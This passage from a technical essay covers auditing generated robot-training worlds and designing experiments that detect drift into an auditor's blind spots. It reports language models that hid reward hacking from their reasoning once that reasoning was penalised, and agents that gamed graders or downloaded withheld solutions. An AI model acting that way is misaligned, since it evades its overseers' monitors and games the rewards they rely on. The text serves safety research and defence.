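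Engineers could find out which kind of repair they have made by pressing objects against the doors before and after the change. If the flags disappear but the objects still pass through, the repair has only made the monitor less likely to catch the fault.

### A reference set that follows the drift

A developer may have good reasons to update the reference set. If the robot now trains in offices as well as apartments, an auditor whose reference set contains only apartments will flag every office. But automatically updating the set with whatever the generator has produced lately is a problem.

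Suppose the auditor counts the objects in each apartment. The original reference apartments have 10 objects on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the auditor flags any apartment more than 4 objects from the reference average. Selection for learning progress then raises the average in new apartments by one object at each step, without changing the spread. The developer can either keep the original reference set or replace it after each audit with the apartments just audited.

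| Step | Average objects in new worlds | Flagged, original reference set | Average objects in refitted reference set | Flagged, refitted reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4.6% | 10 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 11 | 7.3% | 10 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 12 | 16.0% | 11 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 13 | 30.9% | 12 | 7.3% |

With the original reference set, the auditor's flag rate rises almost sevenfold by step 3 and would reach 99.9% after ten steps. Refitting the reference set at each step keeps the rate at 7.3% however far the worlds move, because the auditor then compares new worlds only with those from the previous step.

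The auditor's decisions about individual apartments also change. At step 3, an apartment with 15 objects passes under the refitted reference set but would have gone to a reviewer under the original set. An apartment with 7 objects, which was ordinary at the start, now gets a flag. If crowded apartments are more likely to have faulty physics, the auditor has stopped flagging some of those that most need review.

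Adding only worlds that passed the previous audit slows this process but does not stop it. At step 1, the passing worlds average about 10.8 objects instead of 11, so the reference set still moves most of the distance it would without this filter.

A simple precaution is to keep the original reference set and report flag rates against both it and the updated set. If the rates diverge, the worlds have changed, and the developer can have people look at recent ones before calling them normal. Re-embedding the original worlds with a new encoder is different from updating the set, because the developer's examples of ordinary worlds stay the same.

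### Pressure that nobody planned

A developer can also mistakenly believe that a monitor is held out of training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google avoids penalizing that reasoning because its monitors use it to detect what a model is trying to do.

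According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

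If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. Someone tracking the frequency of hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the affected run was small and not part of any production model. The result also agrees with a deliberate experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), where models penalized for "bad thoughts" hid their intent while most of the misbehavior continued.

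In Google's case, the penalty acted directly on the text that the monitors read, so this was not incidental drift. Redwood Research reports a similar accident at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of episodes in one of those models.

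Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the sample would almost certainly include one, but at 0.01% the chance would be about 1%. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in recorded episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

A developer could test an embedding auditor in much the same way, by replacing some worlds' typicality scores with random numbers. If this changes how often the agent trains on those worlds, or the reward the generator gets for them, the auditor is not held out of training. The test would not detect an engineer who reads the audit report and then adjusts the generator.

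### Which routes make the auditor a target

The earlier criterion for incidental drift, whether a different auditor would have led to different training worlds, applies to developers' decisions as well as to accidents in code. It is met when a developer discards flagged worlds, picks a checkpoint by its audit report or adjusts the generator until the flags go away. The auditor has then become a selection target, even if each decision was reasonable and improved the worlds overall.

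Refitting the reference set does not meet that description on its own. The generator produces the same worlds and the agent trains on them equally often, so any change in the worlds is still incidental. Refitting changes which worlds the auditor scores as typical, so the blind spot can grow even if the share of faulty worlds stays the same. If the developer also discards flagged worlds, the refitted reference set becomes part of the selection because it helps determine which worlds are discarded.

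Both kinds of pressure can act at once. When a developer weights worlds by learning progress and discards the flagged ones, the growth in the blind-spot share splits exactly into two factors:

growth = (average score in the blind spot / average score of all worlds) × (total score of all worlds / total score of unflagged worlds)

The first factor is the incidental part, which also appears in the selection formula, and the second comes from the auditor. Suppose blind-spot worlds score 10% above average, and the auditor flags 5.8% of worlds, which have average scores. The factors are then 1.10 and 1.06, and together they raise a blind-spot share of 3% to 3.5%. Most of that increase would have happened without the auditor.

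No such formula exists for an engineer's decisions, and the factors are harder to separate when the generator changes between rounds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. A developer would have to adapt it to measure properties of worlds instead of traits of models.

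A developer who wants to act on audit results can use one auditor for everyday filtering and keep a second out of every decision. The second should have a different encoder and its own reference set. Filtering with the first auditor will still affect the second to the extent that the two make the same errors. The second also stops being held out the first time someone changes the generator because of its report.

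## How to test for incidental drift

A developer can use an auditor to test whether selection for learning progress makes blind-spot worlds more common, as long as the auditor is kept out of every decision. The experiment proposed below trains the same kind of robot under three conditions, in apartments from the same generator, and nobody looks at the audit results until training is over.

| Condition | How the program chooses training worlds |
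|---|---|
| Selected | Worlds with higher learning-progress scores get more training time |
| Shuffled | The same scores apply, but the program deals them out to worlds at random |
| Unselected | Every world has the same chance |

The shuffled condition is needed because selection concentrates training on a few worlds, which alone makes the mix of worlds vary by chance. Suppose five apartments in the selected condition score 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The shuffled condition reassigns these scores to the apartments at random. Whichever apartment gets the 0.25 takes up the most training time, regardless of its original score.

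A consistent difference between the selected and shuffled conditions therefore comes from whatever the scores respond to. A difference between the shuffled and unselected conditions comes from uneven training time, which could matter if the developer retrains the generator on a narrow set of worlds.

Researchers who simulate evolution use similar controls. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a "neutral shadow model," which reassigns the population changes in a simulated ecosystem to species at random. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes "lockstep" runs. Whenever a creature dies in the original run, a randomly chosen one dies in the lockstep run, so both populations have the same history of births and deaths, but only the original is under selection.

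How often to shuffle depends on the system. Under replay, a world with a high score often keeps it for several rounds. If the program reshuffled every round, each world would get roughly average training time, and the shuffled condition would understate the role of chance. The program should instead pair each shuffled world with one world in the selected condition and give it that world's current score every round. If the generator makes new worlds each round, the program can reshuffle every round.

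Before training starts, the developer fixes the auditor's encoder, reference set, distance formula and flagging threshold. Storing the worlds and running the auditor only after training ends is the surest way to keep its results unseen during training. The generator's prompt should not mention an audit.

### Typicality and flags

After training, the developer can calculate two measures for every round without human review. One is the covariance between the learning-progress and typicality scores. Dividing it by the average learning-progress score gives the expected rise in average typicality from one round, by the selection formula given earlier. If learning-progress scores average 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their correlation with typicality is 0.3, average typicality should rise by 0.3 × 0.05 / 0.16, or about 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger change would mean that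 something besides selection, such as the generator's own edits, is altering the worlds.

This covariance is computed over all the worlds, so it could be zero even if the 1% of worlds in the blind spot score far above average. The flag rate, the other automatic measure, cannot be used to tell whether the blind spot has grown or shrunk, as shown earlier.

### Planted faults

The developer can measure the catch rate by planting a known fault, such as a cupboard door that objects can pass through, and counting how many of the altered apartments the auditor flags. The fault should be planted in a new sample of each round's apartments, because a frozen auditor always gives the same apartments the same scores, so reusing them can't show a change in the catch rate. The developer should also keep an unaltered copy of each sampled apartment. If the auditor flags the altered and unaltered versions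 equally often, it is not responding to the door.

The edit itself may be easier to detect than the fault. *CatchBench* (2026) planted one fault in each of 188 records of coding agents' work. A check for traces of the insertion alone identified the altered step in all 188 records and flagged none of the originals. An auditor could likewise react to a slight change in texture left by the editing tool. Passing the sound twins through the same tool, without changing the door, would help rule this out.

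Supposedly sound worlds can also have faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) read every flag that a language-model auditor had raised on "clean" reports and datasets, and found that some pointed to real defects. Counting those flags as false alarms would have lowered the auditor's score for correct findings.

Testing with planted faults reveals nothing about faults that nobody thought to plant. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this limit in its own test, where the planted defects establish ground truth only for the rules written into it.

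Naturally occurring faults are better test material than inserted ones when a developer has them. One source is the set of fixes that Zarov and colleagues merged during the Avalon run. Each fix provides a pair of environments: the faulty version before it and the repaired version after it. Only some of these pairs would be useful, since many of the fixes dealt with crashes and timeouts.

The developer can also use twins to run a small pilot study. The same robot attempts both apartments at several stages of training, and the developer compares the apartments' learning-progress scores. If the faulty twin never scores higher, selection is unlikely to spread that fault.

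Without twins, it is harder to tell whether a fault caused a high score. Rajan found that 134 coding systems passed tasks with exploitable tests 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan then compared the exploitable tasks with random sets of tasks, matched for difficulty and for whether an attacking model could pass them at all. The gap was no longer statistically clear (*p* = 0.09), although combining three rounds of attacks left a modest effect (*p* = 0.014). Most of the original gap existed because exploitable tasks are, by definition, tasks that a model can pass.

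### Human review

Only a review of randomly chosen worlds can estimate the blind-spot share directly. The developer samples worlds with probability proportional to their training time, and reviewers test how each one behaves without knowing its condition or either of its scores. Afterward, the developer opens the audit results and counts the faulty worlds that the auditor did not flag.

The review misses any fault the reviewers do not test for, and it gives only a rough catch rate. With 30 faulty worlds in the sample, an estimate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the planted faults are still useful.

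The number of worlds to review depends on the size of the rise the developer wants to detect. For a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the usual formula is

worlds per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 worlds per condition. On average, the reviewers would find 8 blind-spot worlds in one condition and 23 in the other. The table applies the formula to this and other changes, most of them from earlier examples.

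| Change in blind-spot share | Worlds to review per condition |
|---|---|
| 3% to 9% (three times as many faulty worlds) | 240 |
| 1% to 3% | 765 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% to 3.6% (a falling catch rate) | 13,900 |
| 1% to 1.25% (one round of replay) | 27,900 |

Human review can therefore detect large shifts but not the small ones that replay from a frozen generator might cause. At half an hour per world, reviewing 765 worlds in each of three conditions would take about 1,150 hours, or roughly seven months for one engineer. If reviewers notice only half the faults, the number of worlds needed doubles to about 1,550 per condition. It also doubles if they wrongly fault 2% of sound worlds.

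Spreading the reviews over all the rounds is better than saving them for the end, because the robot may learn a bad habit from a fault that is common in early rounds but rare by the end. With 20 rounds, 765 reviews come to about 38 per round in each condition.

The developer also needs several runs of each condition. As calculated earlier, 20 rounds of retraining can make a neutral 1% share vary by about 0.9 percentage points between runs. Reviewing more worlds from a single run does not reduce that variation. Nine runs with 85 reviewed worlds each would reduce its effect on the average to 0.3 points while keeping the total at 765 reviews, but would require nine times as much robot training. Some variation would remain, so 765 reviews is a minimum when the generator retrains on its own output.

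### Interpreting the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The blind-spot share is consistently higher in selected runs than in shuffled runs | Incidental drift |
| Selected worlds look more typical and get fewer flags, but their blind-spot share is no higher than in shuffled runs | Harmless convergence on ordinary worlds |
| The share rises by about the same amount in all three conditions | Retraining the generator, not selection |
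| Runs within one condition differ as much as runs from different conditions | Chance |
| Worlds look most typical to whichever auditor the developer was using | A generator, or its developers, responding to the auditor |

If the experiment finds incidental drift, the other measures help explain it. When faulty worlds are more common but the catch rate is steady, selection favors the fault, so the developer should repair the generator or change the learning-progress score. When the catch rate falls but faulty worlds are no more common, selection favors faulty worlds that look ordinary, and a better auditor would help.

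The three conditions cannot show whether the generator responds to the auditor, because the auditor runs only after training. To test for that, the developer needs two more groups of runs that use audit results in the normal way, one with auditor A and one with auditor B. Both auditors then score all the worlds. If the worlds from the A runs score as more typical under A, and those from the B runs under B, the worlds depend on which auditor was used.

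Finding no difference would be weak evidence that selection has no effect. If reviewers found 8 blind-spot worlds among 765 in each of the selected and shuffled conditions, the true difference could still be anywhere from about −1 to +1 percentage points. Since the observed share is only about 1%, selection might have doubled it without the review detecting the change.

### A second encoder and the original reference set

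Developers can take precautions before the experiment, such as adding an auditor with a different encoder, which may catch faults that the first one misses. The closest evidence comes from language-model auditors. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent turns ordinary software into a training environment and another audits the result. In a test on ten programs, an auditor built on a different model from the builder found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than one built on the same model. Both auditors found all the critical problems, and most of the additional ones were minor or moderate.

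In one case, the auditor that shared the builder's model accepted patient records as realistic. The other auditor, which used a different model, read the setup script and found that the builder had made up the records, although comments in the script attributed them to public health agencies. The second auditor did better because it looked at different evidence, not just because it used a different model.

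Dong's results also favor combining different kinds of evidence. Of 140 datasets with planted faults, a rule-based validator caught 92 and a language model caught 65. Together they caught 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were independent. Adding more language models was less efficient. On ordinary code, eight readings by one auditor caught 30.0% of defective programs and wrongly flagged 16.0% of correct ones. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% but wrongly flagged 36.0%.

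Two embedding auditors that each flag 5% of sound worlds could together flag up to 10%. For the 30,509 tasks in the Avalon run, the second auditor could add about 1,500 reviews, or about 750 hours of work at half an hour each. And if both encoders receive only still frames, neither can detect a permeable door.

Keeping the original reference set, the precaution described earlier, has almost no downside except that the auditor will also flag new kinds of worlds that the developer added on purpose.

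### Checks on dynamics, rewards and code

A developer can also test directly whether worlds behave correctly. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited 520 programs that generate visual puzzles for training. They requested 16 puzzles from each program, or 8,320 in all, and 99.07% generated successfully. They then checked that the image was not blank, that the question and answer were present, and that the grader accepted the stored answer and rejected a fixed wrong one. They gave 502 programs the top grade for quality and rewrote the other 18.

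Such checks are easy to run, but they assume that the stored answer is correct. The paper prints the code of one program that can generate a question about how many times a clock's hands overlap in six hours, and it always stores 5 as the answer. The correct answer depends on the starting time, since the hands overlap five times between 12:30 and 6:30 but six times between 1:00 and 7:00. This question would pass all of those checks, and an embedding auditor would probably rate it as typical.

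Checks written by language models also need to be tested. Aggarwal and colleagues compared several ways of judging 60 attempts by an agent. Scripts written by a language model matched human judgments only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they could not read the files the agent produced. A model using a checklist and the correct answers matched human judgments 93.3% of the time. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair coding tasks rejected the correct solution. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches this error before it affects training.

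A useful check on rewards is to try strategies that should earn nothing or almost nothing, such as only shoving mugs at closed cupboards in the household example. In one Avalon environment, agents had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Zarov's team looked for such clusters of identical scores in audits every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The team also examined what the three best sessions in each environment had produced.

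Repairing one fault can lead agents to exploit another. Some coding repositories contained the official solution in their later history, so the Avalon team removed that history. In one audit afterward, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the solution from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Some of the team's safeguards also blocked honest work and needed correcting.

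### Random and targeted review

In a blind human review of 600 environments from *POSEIDON*, 573 (95.5%) met every criterion. The other 27 failed at least one or remained unresolved. If the same rate holds across all 97,659 environments, about 4,400 would fail or remain unresolved, plausibly between roughly 3,000 and 6,300.

The generator in *POSEIDON* also uses diagnoses from its automatic checker to revise rejected environments, for up to three rounds each. This recovered 49.4% of the environments rejected at first. Some revisions probably fixed real faults, but others may only have satisfied the checker. Comparing human failure rates for revised environments and those that passed immediately would help distinguish the two.

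Random review is inefficient if the goal is to find faults rather than count them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied agents that learned to pass weak coding tests without solving the problem. Auditing the tasks with the lowest pass rates first and penalizing cheating suppressed the behavior with half the audits needed for full coverage.

A developer can combine the two approaches by reviewing suspicious worlds more often and correcting for this in the estimate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 apartments are crowded, and reviewers examine 10% of the crowded apartments and 1% of the rest. Each faulty apartment they find counts as 10 if it is crowded and 100 if it is not. If they find five faulty apartments that are crowded and one that is not, the estimate is 150 faulty apartments, or 1.5%. Without the correction, it would be 6 out of 190, or 3.2%. The correction works only if every apartment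 has some chance of review, including those that both auditors consider ordinary.
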